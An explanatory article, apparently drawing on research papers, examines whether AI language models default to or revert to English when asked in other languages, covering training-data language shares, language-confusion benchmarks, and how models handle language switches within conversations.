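# English as the Default Language of AI Models, and Whether They Revert to It When Asked in Other Languages

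## What does it mean to call English a model's default language?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT have, as far as outsiders can tell, learned from much more text in English than in any other language, and many people conclude that English is their default. They may mean that a model answers in English when the choice is unclear, that it works through problems in English whatever the language of the question, or that it represents ideas in something close to English. Strictly, a model's default language is the one it uses when nothing in the prompt (the text the user supplies) settles the choice. Looser uses of the term cover at least five separate claims, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the others.

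### How a model produces text

A model takes in and puts out tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of many thousands. A common English word is usually one token, while a Swahili word often takes several. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token on the list as the next one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product of many small steps:

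P(reply | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × P(x₃ | prompt, x₁, x₂) × …

Here each x is a token of the reply and the bar means "given". A reply comes out in Swahili because Swahili tokens were likely enough at each step, not because any term in this product sets the language. The opening words matter a good deal, since a reply that begins in Swahili is more likely to continue in Swahili.

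The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer revises the numbers based on the tokens that came before, and only the last layer's result is turned into probabilities for words. The numbers in the intermediate layers are not text in any language, so researchers need special methods to tell whether they are closer to English or to Swahili.

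Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of text and adjust its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training uses example conversations, ratings of the model's replies and similar methods to turn it into an assistant. A model's language habits can come from either stage. Pretraining largely determines how well it handles Swahili, for example, and post-training can teach it to answer in the user's language.

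A conversation can include two kinds of text besides the user's messages and the model's answers. The company that runs a chatbot usually places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's first message. If those instructions are in English, a conversation that looks entirely Swahili to the user contains some English. Reasoning models also write a thinking trace before the final answer. This working text can run to thousands of words and may be in a different language from the answer.

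Researchers call a language high-resource if plenty of text is available for training and low-resource if there is little. The terms don't refer to the number of speakers. Swahili has tens of millions of speakers but is still usually considered low-resource.

### How much of the training text is English

Few developers publish the share of each language in their training data. Meta did in 2023 for Llama 2, a model that anyone could download. *MEXA* (2024) reproduces the company's table, in which English makes up 89.70% of the pretraining data and Ukrainian, one of the smaller entries, makes up 0.07%. Another 8.38% is of unknown language, mainly programming code, according to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), which leaves about 2% for all human languages other than English. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) notes that OpenAI had posted language statistics on GitHub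 for the documents behind its older GPT-3, but both GPT-3 and Llama 2 are now outdated.

The language mix of later models is less well documented. *ÜberWeb* (2026) puts the multilingual share of the training data at 8% for Llama 3.2 and 12% for SmolLM3, a small open model, but notes that precise counts for each language are often unavailable. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases and found that only two met their standard for disclosing the mix of languages. Llama 2 received credit for this disclosure, but Llama 3.1 did not. None of the 14 releases with open training data met the standard, although in principle anyone could download that data and measure the mix.

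European law has not filled the gap so far. Since August 2026 the European Union has enforced a requirement that developers publish a summary of their training content. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running assessment by a Dublin research group, lists 80 such summaries and 46 models that appear to lack one. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text as "Multilingual, with strong English coverage" but gives no percentage. The training data for Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model, contains 17 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages, each represented according to its natural frequency on the web. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives no English percentage either.

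In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) estimated the language mix of models' training data, which developers leave out. They had base models write 100,000 passages of 1,000 tokens each without a prompt, then ran a language identifier over each model's output. They assumed that a model without a prompt would roughly reproduce the mix it learned from. For comparison, they sampled Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers draw on.

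| Text | English | Largest other language |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (sample) | 43.0% | Russian, 9.8% |
| Llama 2 (Meta's own figure) | 89.7% | none above 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (estimate) | 92.3% | Chinese, 2.6% |
| Gemma 3, from Google (estimate) | 74.9% | Spanish, 6.2% |
| Qwen 3, from Alibaba (estimate) | 73.4% | Chinese, 22.8% |
| LLM-jp-3, from Japan (estimate) | 63.4% | Japanese, 36.4% |

These estimates are rough. Takase and Honda checked the method against Meta's figures for Llama 2 and got rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model. A rank correlation measures whether the languages come in the same order of size, so it gives little evidence of whether the true figure is 92.3%, 88% or 95%. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Still, the Llama 3.1 estimate fits the 8% multilingual share reported elsewhere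 for the Llama 3 family, and the method's errors are unlikely to account for the wide gap between these models and the web.

### Five claims about one question

Suppose a shopkeeper in Mombasa writes to a chatbot in Swahili. She wants a loan (*mkopo*) of 100,000 shillings for a year, at interest (*riba*) of 2% a month. She asks how much she will pay back, and whether she should go to a bank or to her savings group (*chama*).

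Testing whether English is the fallback language requires a message with no language in it, and her question in Swahili plainly calls for a reply in Swahili. If she sends only the figures 100000, 2% and 12, and the model repeatedly explains the repayments in English, then English looks like its default in the strict sense. Replies scattered over several languages would count against this. So would replies that follow the language of the system prompt, because the prompt would then have settled the choice. A careful tester therefore varies the system prompt or leaves it out.

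Takase and Honda's experiment comes close to such a test for base models. Llama 3.1 produced English about nine times in ten, but Qwen 3 produced Chinese in more than a fifth of its passages, so the "default" in these models is a set of probabilities across languages, with English the most likely. It is less clear whether assistants have the same default. When Takase and Honda tested versions of Llama 2 trained further from the base model, the mix of languages in the output matched the pretraining data less closely, with rank correlations of about 0.6.

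Reversion to English is different, because the shopkeeper sends her full question in Swahili and still gets a reply in English. One such reply proves little, so researchers count how often it happens over many prompts. They have built several scores for language confusion, which is any unintended use of the wrong language. If a model replied in Swahili throughout a large and varied sample, that would refute the claim that it reverts to English. Stray replies in Arabic would show confusion, but not a tendency toward English. Some well-known models did revert to English not long ago. *Tagengo* (2024) reported that Llama 3 often replied in English to prompts in other languages.

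A third claim is that the model writes its thinking trace in English even when it is asked a question in another language. If the developer shows the trace, users can check this by reading it. For example, a trace might begin "The user wants a 12-month loan at 2% a month" and lead to an answer in Swahili. English traces for a wide range of Swahili questions would support the claim, and Swahili traces would refute it if the model had not been told to think in Swahili. But some companies show users only a summary of the trace, and the language of a summary is weak evidence about the language of the original.

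English can also be a model's latent language, meaning the language whose words the intermediate layers most resemble while the model processes a prompt. Suppose the model is about to produce *mkopo*, Swahili for "loan". If the middle layers most resemble the English word, and the Swahili word replaces it only near the last layer, English is the latent language for that word. Researchers can test this with the logit lens, which reads an intermediate layer as if it were the last one. The claim that English is the latent language would be false if the layers resembled Swahili words throughout, or no language's words in particular. Replies and traces can't settle the question, since both are output. Even a positive result would show only that the layers resemble English words, which doesn't establish that the model translates the question into English.

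The last claim, about content, is that English text supplies the facts and values of an answer, whatever language the answer is in. The shopkeeper's sum shows how this could happen. If her lender charges 2% on the full 100,000 every month, she repays 124,000 shillings. If the lender charges interest only on what she still owes, and she pays in equal instalments, she repays about 113,500. Suppose her lender uses the first method. A reply in perfect Swahili could still assume the second without saying so, advise her to check her credit score and leave out the *chama*. That advice would suit a borrower somewhere else. The claim would gain support if the same assumptions appeared in replies to an American asking in English. Replies that followed Kenyan practice wherever it differs from American practice would count against it.

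It is harder to show that English text caused such a reply. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) points out that a lean toward American values could come from the training data or from later fine-tuning by American companies. It asked ten models 63 survey questions in eleven languages, and the answers leaned toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, of which only the United States is mainly English-speaking.

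### Why one claim does not imply another

A model can reason in English and still answer in faultless Swahili. During post-training, developers can reward replies in the user's language without rewarding any particular language in the reasoning trace. If a shopkeeper asks in Swahili how much they will pay, the model might work out 124,000 in English, then begin its reply "Utalipa jumla ya shilingi 124,000" ("You will pay a total of 124,000 shillings"). If the app hides the trace, the shopkeeper won't see any English.

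Other combinations are just as possible. A model might answer in English when a message contains only numbers, but never revert to English when the message is in Swahili. It might write its reasoning trace in Swahili while its middle layers favour English words. It might revert to English and still give sound advice about *chamas*. The five claims could well be correlated across models, since a large share of English in pretraining plausibly makes all of them more likely. But one claim doesn't imply another, because post-training can make one false while the others remain true.

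### English as a "native language"

*Don't Trust ChatGPT when your Question is not in English* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) stated the presumption early. It concluded that in GPT-3.5, the model tested through ChatGPT, English was "functioning as the model's native language". The idea came from a distinction linguists make between three kinds of bilingual people. Compound bilinguals draw on a single store of concepts for both languages, coordinate bilinguals keep two separate stores, and subordinate bilinguals translate a task into their dominant language, work out the answer there and translate it back. Zhang and colleagues argued that GPT-3.5 behaved to a substantial degree like a subordinate bilingual.

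On 50 common-sense questions, ChatGPT scored 68% in English and between 48% and 58% in five other languages. On 50 general-knowledge questions, it scored 96% in both English and French but only 68% in Chinese. When asked to write 250 job application letters in Chinese, it ended fewer than 1% with a proper Chinese sign-off and more than half with a literal translation of "Sincerely".

In one test, the researchers asked ChatGPT in Chinese about a famous brand of baseball bat. Chinese has different words for the animal and the club, yet ChatGPT gave the same sort of answer whichever word the prompt contained. When the researchers used "tiger" instead, it correctly replied that the question made no sense. They took this as strong evidence that the model was working through English, where the animal and the club are both called "bat".

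This evidence is suggestive, but it has other explanations. A reader can guess what the wrong word was meant to be from "baseball" and "brand", but not from "tiger". The lower scores could also be due to the model having learned from less Chinese text, with no translation step. Zhang and colleagues saw only the model's output, so their evidence bears least directly on internal translation, which is what "native language" most naturally suggests. The letters are better evidence about content, since they were in Chinese but followed English conventions.

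In the same research, ChatGPT wrote its Chinese letters in Chinese, while Llama 2 usually answered in English when the question was in another language. Calling English the "native language" of both models would hide this difference, which is the first one a user notices.

### Who writes to models in other languages

More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026), which gives no exact percentage. OpenAI counts adults on individual plans who were active in the week before the start of the month, and assigns each user the language they used in the most messages. Someone who writes mostly in English and sometimes in Swahili therefore counts as an English user, so the share who ever write in another language is probably higher.

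OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT. If the June share holds for all of them, over 500 million people use it mainly in languages other than English. The most common of these are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have had the largest percentage increases in their share of users since July 2023. Arabic, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese are all outside the ten most common languages in the Common Crawl sample that Takase and Honda examined.

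## Do models answer in English when asked in another language?

For many of these users, the clearest sign of an English default would be an English reply to a message in Arabic or Burmese. Some well-known models routinely replied this way in 2023 and 2024. Leading models tested since then rarely do so when asked in widely used languages, though they are less reliable in languages with very little training text. Some small models still reply in English even when asked in widely used languages.

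The relevant tests use a single request that makes the reply language clear, either because the whole prompt is in that language or because an English prompt asks for it by name. *OLA* (2026) points out that prompts that mix languages raise a separate problem, because the model has to infer which language the user wants.

### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Most research on this question uses the Language Confusion Benchmark or its scores. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024). They all worked at Cohere, which sells multilingual models, including some of those they tested.

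The benchmark covers 15 languages: English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese. One part has 2,600 prompts that should be answered in the language they are written in, such as a Chinese question about how to clean and look after chopsticks and a German one about how to calculate the Gini index. The other part has 4,500 English prompts that should be answered in a different language, which is given either in a separate instruction ("Respond in French") or within the request itself ("Generate an essay in Korean").

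Each model writes at most 100 tokens per reply, or about 75 words of English. Software splits the reply into lines and runs a language identifier called fastText on every line of more than four words. Identifiers do badly on single words, so the software checks for those differently. In languages with a non-Latin script, such as Korean, it searches for words from an English word list. In languages with a Latin script, such as French, it searches for characters from other scripts, so it would catch a Chinese character in a French sentence but miss an English word.

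Marchisio and colleagues turn these checks into three scores:

- Line-level pass rate (L) = replies with every line in the expected language ÷ all replies
- Word-level pass rate (W) = replies with no wrong lines and no wrong words ÷ replies with no wrong lines
- Combined pass rate = 2 × L × W ÷ (L + W), the harmonic mean of the two

The word-level rate ignores every reply that failed the line test, so it can be misleading on its own. Suppose a model answers 100 Arabic prompts, one in Arabic and 99 in English. Its line-level pass rate is 1%. If the Arabic reply contains no English words, the model's word-level pass rate is 100%. The ordinary average of the two rates is 50.5%. The harmonic mean is 2 × 0.01 × 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 2%, which much better reflects how rarely the model replied in Arabic.

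A reply fails the line test if even one line is in the wrong language. A reply entirely in English therefore counts the same as an Arabic reply with one line of English or French. The score measures language confusion in general, so you have to read the replies to tell whether a failure was a reversion to English.

### The 2024 scores

The table shows line-level pass rates for some of the models that Marchisio and colleagues tested.

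| Model | Prompts in the reply language | English prompts asking for another language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.1% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% |
| Command R+ (August 2024 version) | 99.3% | 95.4% |

Llama 2 and Llama 3 did revert to English. Marchisio and colleagues attribute the models' low scores to a tendency to reply in English. Both models had a pass rate of 0% on Korean prompts. Llama 3's was 8% on Chinese prompts and 31% on German ones, but 98.3% on Spanish ones. Both models' averages are slightly inflated because they include English prompts. Without those, Llama 2 would score about 45% and Llama 3 about 42%.

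Llama 3.1 came out only three months after Llama 3, but it almost always replied in the right language when the prompt was in that language. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same improvement in the smaller versions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 often switched languages, mostly to English, while Llama 3.1 at that size was nearly perfect. Takase and Honda estimate that Llama 3.1 was trained on overwhelmingly English text. A model can evidently be trained this way and still answer in the user's language, which fits Marchisio and colleagues' view that English-centred post-training probably caused the earlier failures.

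Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024), reproduced the scores for two OpenAI models on prompts written in the reply language, getting 99.26% for GPT-4 Turbo and 99.05% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their figures match the original ones in all 14 languages they list, which would be very unlikely if the models had written new replies. They probably scored the original replies again, in which case the match confirms the scoring but adds no new evidence about the models.

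English prompts that ask for another language were harder for every model in the table. Llama 3.1 passed 97.1% of the prompts asking for Indonesian but 51.5% of those asking for Korean, and it still tended to answer some of them in English. GPT-4o lost most of its points on a group of long, complicated prompts, scoring 82.1% there and more than 97% on the two simpler groups. One of the complicated prompts supplies an English text, asks for a list of the statistical techniques it mentions and ends with "Reply in Turkish". A user might well want the techniques' names in English, so some of these failures may not be mistakes.

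### How much English is too much?

The rule for counting English can change the result completely. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese on four small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Ministral and Gemma 3). A reply failed if any word in it contained characters from outside the expected language. They applied this rule twice, first ignoring English and then counting it as an error.

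| Prompts | Replies that pass if English is ignored | Replies that pass if English is an error |
|---|---|---|
| In the reply language | 96.12% | 83.48% |
| In English, asking for another language | 93.66% | 43.88% |

Most of the intruding text was therefore English. On prompts in the reply language, it was mostly isolated words, since only about 0.35% of all words broke the stricter rule. A Korean reply with one English software term would fail under that rule, although few Korean readers would object to it. Choo and colleagues argue that English abbreviations, technical terms and section headings are often normal in other languages, and that ignoring them better reflects real use.

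When the prompt was in English, about 22% of the words broke the stricter rule. That is too many to be just a few technical terms, and suggests long English passages or whole replies in English. Small models of this kind still seem to tend toward the language of the prompt, even when instructed to use another.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Marchisio and colleagues removed prompts that call for code, equations, lists, multiple-choice answers or very short answers, because language identifiers do badly on such text. People often ask chatbots for these things. The benchmark tends to exclude requests like the shopkeeper's loan calculation, which involves figures and short lines. The benchmark also has no Swahili, and all 15 of its languages are widely used and have a good deal of text online.

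Because of the 100-token limit, the benchmark misses errors that occur later in a reply. If a model had a 1.1% chance of slipping in every 100 tokens, as GPT-4o's score might suggest, about one in ten replies of 1,000 tokens would contain a slip. The real figure is probably lower, since a model that reverts to English often does so at the start, but the benchmark can't show whether it is. The limit also favours models that split a language into many small tokens, because they write fewer words before the cut-off and have fewer chances to fail.

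Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, decided against using the benchmark for two other reasons. Some of its prompts call for a natural mix of languages, and its language identifier sometimes makes mistakes. Such mistakes could explain why GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Cohere's models all had their lowest or nearly lowest score in Indonesian, which software easily confuses with Malay. When a model scores 99%, much of the remaining 1% may be measurement error, so the benchmark is of little use for ranking the best models when the prompt and the expected reply are in the same language.

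### Longer replies and small models

*Language-Aware Token Boosting* (Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng, 2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on summarising up to 1,000 news articles in each of eight languages. When the prompt was in the article's language but didn't specify a language for the summary, the model used the wrong language for 98.9% of the Chinese articles and 40.6% of the French ones. An explicit instruction cut these rates to 9.1% and 0.2%. The problem persisted most in Korean, where the rate fell from 99.6% to 27.3%.

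Llama 3 was two years old by then, so the absolute figures are mostly of historical interest, but the size of the drop is more informative. The model wrote summaries in Chinese nine times in ten when a single sentence told it to, but without that instruction it defaulted to English even when the prompt was in Chinese.

Some small models still often fail to write in German, even though German text is plentiful. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, measured the share of each model's summaries that were in German. It was 39.6% for SmolLM 1.7B, 42.1% for Gemma 2 2B and 45.8% for EuroLLM 1.7B, which was designed for European languages. Four larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o Mini, reached at least 99%. Small models are cheap and run on ordinary computers, so they appeal to public bodies that don't want to send documents to an outside company.

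Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, tested another common case, prompts that include worked examples. They ran the Language Confusion Benchmark on six small open models (at most 4 billion parameters) and put four examples before each prompt, sometimes in the language of the expected reply and sometimes in another. The models showed more language confusion when the expected language used a non-Latin script. But when the examples were in a different language from the expected reply, those in non-Latin scripts caused less confusion than those in Latin script.

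This gives developers a reason not to use English examples by default. The cause of the pattern is less clear. Philippy and colleagues found no strong link with the amount of text available in a language or with the similarity between the two languages. They also report a correlation of 0.63 between how much confusion a language causes when used in examples and how much occurs when it is the expected language. This is hard to reconcile with their result for scripts, where languages with more confusion as the expected language caused less when used in examples.

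### Leading models since 2025

Zhang, Huang and colleagues ran a narrower but cleaner test on commercial models, having them translate English sentences into languages with non-Latin scripts, including Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They kept only sentences whose reference translation contains no Latin letters, so any Latin letter in a model's translation was probably a mistake. The table shows the share of replies with at least one stray character.

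| Model | Latin letters | Chinese or Japanese characters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.35% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50% | 0.04% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.67% | 0.57% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 1.06% | 0.67% |
| Grok-4 | 1.21% | 0.18% |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.07% | 2.27% |

A reply written entirely in English would also count as containing Latin letters, so full reversion to English can't have been more common than the middle column shows. It was probably much rarer, since one leftover word is enough for a reply to be counted. These rates are low for a task that always gives the model an English sentence. They don't cover French or Swahili, because the test can't tell one Latin-script language from another.

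*Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 397B, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each model wrote stories of four to six sentences and held short lessons with a language learner in 203 languages. Each also did longer writing tasks, such as an email asking a former professor for career advice, in 141. GlotLID, a language identifier, then checked whether the text was in the requested language.

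Most of the stories and lessons were in the requested language. In the longer tasks, all five models scored near the maximum in the six languages with the most resources, and their scores were similar in the groups of languages with mid-level resources. For Spanish or Japanese speakers, then, models of this class no longer seem to have a problem with simply reverting to English in a single exchange.

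Mukherjee and colleagues are more concerned. They multiply GPT-4o's 2% failure rate on the Language Confusion Benchmark by more than 2 billion daily queries, and calculate that ChatGPT still answers in the wrong language more than 40 million times a day. This assumes that real queries fail as often as those in the benchmark, but many real queries are in English, where GPT-4o made no mistakes, and GPT-4o is an old model. The true number could easily be several times smaller, though it would still affect many people.

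The evidence covers frontier models up to spring 2026. Comparable figures for later models, such as GPT-6 Astra, do not appear to be public. Some newer work tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, rather than single replies. *BabelArena* (2026) uses a Gemini model to judge whether everything an agent writes to the user is in the right language. The language score is separate from the task score, so an agent can complete its task and still fail on language.

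### Languages with little text

The five models in Mukherjee and colleagues' test diverged in the two groups of languages with the fewest resources, which contain 82 of the 141 languages in the longer writing tasks. The models could reply that they were unable to do the task, but they usually produced something wrong instead. The models' answers about which languages they support were a poor guide to their performance. Across 20 versions of the question, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite listed only 18 languages, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each listed 187. Yet Flash-Lite was the best of the five at keeping to the requested language in the hardest groups.

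Part of the shortfall comes from measurement error. Mukherjee and colleagues ran GlotLID on genuine text in 201 languages and found that it gave exactly the right label only 81.4% of the time, partly because it classifies some dialects and scripts differently. But in the languages used for the longer tasks, GlotLID was slightly more accurate on the two lowest groups than on the rest, so its errors don't explain why the models did worse in those groups. Poor machine translation of the prompts seems to explain only a little of the gap.

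A model that fails to write in one of these languages doesn't necessarily write in English instead. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) asked a Gemini model and GPT-4o Mini for several kinds of text in Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa, and in Fongbe, a much smaller language spoken mainly in Benin. GlotLID, a language identification tool, classified 89% of Gemini's Hausa texts and 100% of GPT-4o Mini's as Hausa. For Fongbe, the figures were 63% and 53%.

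Of the texts that failed the Fongbe check, GlotLID labelled 32 as English, 24 as Yoruba and 23 as French, making English the most common label, though Yoruba and French together outnumbered it. Yoruba is spoken in the same region and French is Benin's official language, so the models may have switched to languages that appear alongside Fongbe in their training text. Some of the texts may also have been in close relatives of Fongbe that GlotLID couldn't identify. Results also varied widely by task, with Gemini passing the check on 100% of tightly constrained requests for Fongbe and on 12% of requests for dialogue.

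### When the other language is Chinese or Spanish

Even in languages with plenty of text, models sometimes mix in languages other than English. Choo and colleagues give an example in which Llama 3.1 uses Ukrainian words in a Korean reply. In the translation test, 2.27% of replies from Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, contained stray Chinese or Japanese characters, the highest rate in the table. Latin letters were still about twice as common, although the English source sentence may have contributed to that.

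A much more dramatic case comes from research on unlearning, or adjusting a trained model so that it no longer reveals particular information. For *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) invented 40 people and wrote seven questions and answers about each, on topics such as birthday, job and religion. They translated these into German, Chinese, Russian and Korean, then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2, on all five versions until the models had nearly memorized the material.

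They then tried to make the models forget some of the facts, using only the English versions. The method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by making the memorised answer less probable. Afterwards they asked the questions again in all five languages. They scored the replies by splitting each one into overlapping strings of three to six words and measuring the share of strings that were not in the question's language.

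| Language of the question | Llama 2 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.46 | 100.00 |
| German | 0.89 | 100.00 |
| Russian | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| Korean | 0.00 | 95.71 |
| Chinese | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Qwen2 now answered almost everything in Chinese, even questions in English, while Llama 2 kept to the language of the question. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 and a slightly different set of languages, the model tended to answer English questions in Spanish. The effect disappeared from both Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 when the researchers used all the languages for unlearning.

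Hwang and colleagues suggest that models with closely linked languages could avoid the training's penalty on English words by giving the same answer in another language. Llama 2, they suggest, could not do this because its languages are less closely linked. Their measurements of the models' internal activity offer some support, since Chinese was the closest language to English in Qwen2 and Spanish was the closest in Llama 3.1, though only slightly closer than German. The explanation fits Llama 3.1 well, because English questions were almost the only ones affected, but it fits Qwen2 less well. That model also switched away from German, Russian and Korean, though the training had not penalised answers in those languages.

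Ordinary users would not encounter a model in this state, and the experiment used a small set of invented facts. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that a model must fall back on English when it stops working normally. Qwen2 fell back on Chinese, which Takase and Honda estimate to be the second most common language in the training text of its successor, Qwen 3.

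## Which language does a model choose when a conversation mixes languages?

A request in a single language leaves little doubt about which language to answer in, but a conversation that mixes languages can be less clear. The shopkeeper in Mombasa might discuss her loan in Swahili for several messages, then read the bank's terms in English and type her next question in English. She may want to change languages, or she may have switched only because the terms were in front of her. In the tests so far, most models tend not to reply in English in doubtful cases like this, which is the opposite of what we would expect if English were their default.

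### When the user switches partway through

When a user switches languages mid-conversation, a model could answer in the language of the latest message (query-following) or continue in the language of the earlier conversation (context-anchoring). In *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026) tested which approach leading models take.

They started with 182 English conversations from MultiChallenge, a benchmark that tests whether a model uses facts and follows instructions from earlier messages. In one conversation, the user sets a limit of four words per sociological theory, and the model should still keep to it several messages later. The conversations have 3 to 19 turns, with a median of 7, and end with a user message for the model to answer.

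Kim and colleagues translated everything into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, then combined the versions so that the language changed only at the final message. For example, some conversations switched from English to Spanish, and others from Spanish to English. The five models answered without a thinking trace, and GPT-4o Mini judged whether each reply was in the language of the final message.

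| Model | Replies that follow a switch out of English | Replies that follow a switch into English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1% | 7.7% |
| Command R+ | 89.3% | 0.8% |

Every model switched languages with the user more often when the user left English than when the user switched to it. The gap was very small for GPT-5 and very large for Claude and Command R+, which almost never switched back to English. All five models replied in English every time when the whole conversation was in English, so an inability to write English doesn't explain the gap.

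Gemini also followed the switch into English less often in longer conversations, with a rate of 82.4% in those of 3 to 5 turns and 60.9% in those of 11 or more. GPT-5 showed no such decline. DeepSeek, a model from a Chinese company, switched from English into Chinese only 73.1% of the time, compared with more than 91% for the other three languages, so a model doesn't always favour its developer's home language either.

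### Claude fits neither policy

Kim and colleagues class Claude and Command R+ as context-anchoring. They suggest this might come from training models to be consistent and not to go along with everything a user does. But both models nearly always switched away from English when the user switched to Spanish, whereas a model anchored to the earlier conversation would have stayed in English.

The results for pairs without English make this clearer. Kim and colleagues ran these only on GPT-5 and Claude. GPT-5 again followed the user, at least 96% of the time. Claude followed a switch from Spanish to Arabic in 81.3% of conversations, but a switch from Arabic to Spanish in only 19.2%. If the remaining replies were all in the conversation's other language, Claude answered in Arabic about 81% of the time in both cases. The same calculation works for the other pairs:

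| Languages in the conversation | Language Claude favoured | Its share when the last message was in it | Its share when only the earlier messages were in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | Arabic | 96.7% | 95.6% |
| English and Spanish | Spanish | 97.3% | 94.0% |
| English and Chinese | Chinese | 94.0% | 90.1% |
| English and German | German | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| Spanish and Arabic | Arabic | 81.3% | 80.8% |
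| German and Chinese | German | 64.3% | 64.8% |

The figures in the last column are upper limits, because the judge recorded only whether a reply was in the language of the final message. Even so, Claude's choice seems to have depended on which two languages were present and hardly at all on which came last. Claude favored each of the other four languages over English, which is close to the opposite of an English default.

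The result is also strange because all but one of the messages in each conversation were in the same language, which I would expect to matter more than it did. The pattern is worth testing again.

### Telling the model which language to use

Kim and colleagues then added a system prompt: "Always respond in the language of the user's most recent message." Even with this instruction, the models followed switches into English slightly less often than before. Claude's rate fell from 7.7% to 7.1%, Command R+'s from 0.8% to 0.7% and GPT-5's from 95.1% to 94.0%.

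Kim and colleagues conclude that simple instructions don't easily override the behaviour. They tried only one wording, on three models, and always in a system prompt. A user who types "please answer in English" might have more success.

In *Model ignores user language*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reports that a rule to answer in the language of the latest message worked badly, and that they added a second model to detect the language. Another got reliable results by detecting the user's language with separate software and putting it in the system prompt, along with the browser and website language settings. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that telling the model which language to use works better than leaving it to identify the language itself.

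### How far these results go

Kim and colleagues gave the models ready-made conversation histories, translated with Google Translate. A model might behave differently after writing several Spanish replies of its own. The translations were also rough. GPT-4o Mini corrected 17.9% of the turns, and native speakers checked only ten conversations each in Spanish and Chinese and none in German or Arabic. Poor translation probably affects the accuracy of an answer more than the model's choice of language, but it could make a history look less like ordinary Arabic or German.

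All four languages have plenty of training text, so the results may not carry over to languages with less, such as Swahili. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Kim and colleagues also report that switching languages did not make the models worse at the tasks. That holds for four of them, whose scores after a switch into English were within three points of their scores in conversations entirely in the other language. But GPT-5's score fell from 58.7% to 52.5%, more than the variation of up to three points between repeated runs. GPT-5 was also the model that most consistently followed the user into English, and doing so may have lowered its score, although the effect is small and nobody has tried to reproduce it.

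### Two languages in one message

People also mix languages within a message. In *OLA*, researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, examined 335 such Korean-English conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs. Users specified the reply language in only 45 of them, so the model usually has to infer it.

To test these guesses, the researchers had GPT-4o insert noun phrases from one language into questions in the other. For example, an English question about why people do warm-up sets before exercise had "warm-up set" and "exercise" in Korean. Linguists call English the matrix language here because it supplies the grammar. Six native speakers, three of each language, marked which language they would expect in reply, and the researchers kept the questions on which at least two of them agreed. The annotators expected replies in the matrix language.

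When the grammar was Korean, the models almost always answered in Korean, as expected. The table shows how often they answered in English when the grammar was English and the inserted words were Korean, Chinese or Indonesian.

| Model | With Korean words | With Chinese words | With Indonesian words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7% | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4% | 8.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2% | 79.4% | 44.4% |
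| EXAONE 4 | 52.3% | 67.7% | 68.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 57.4% | 32.5% | 31.5% |

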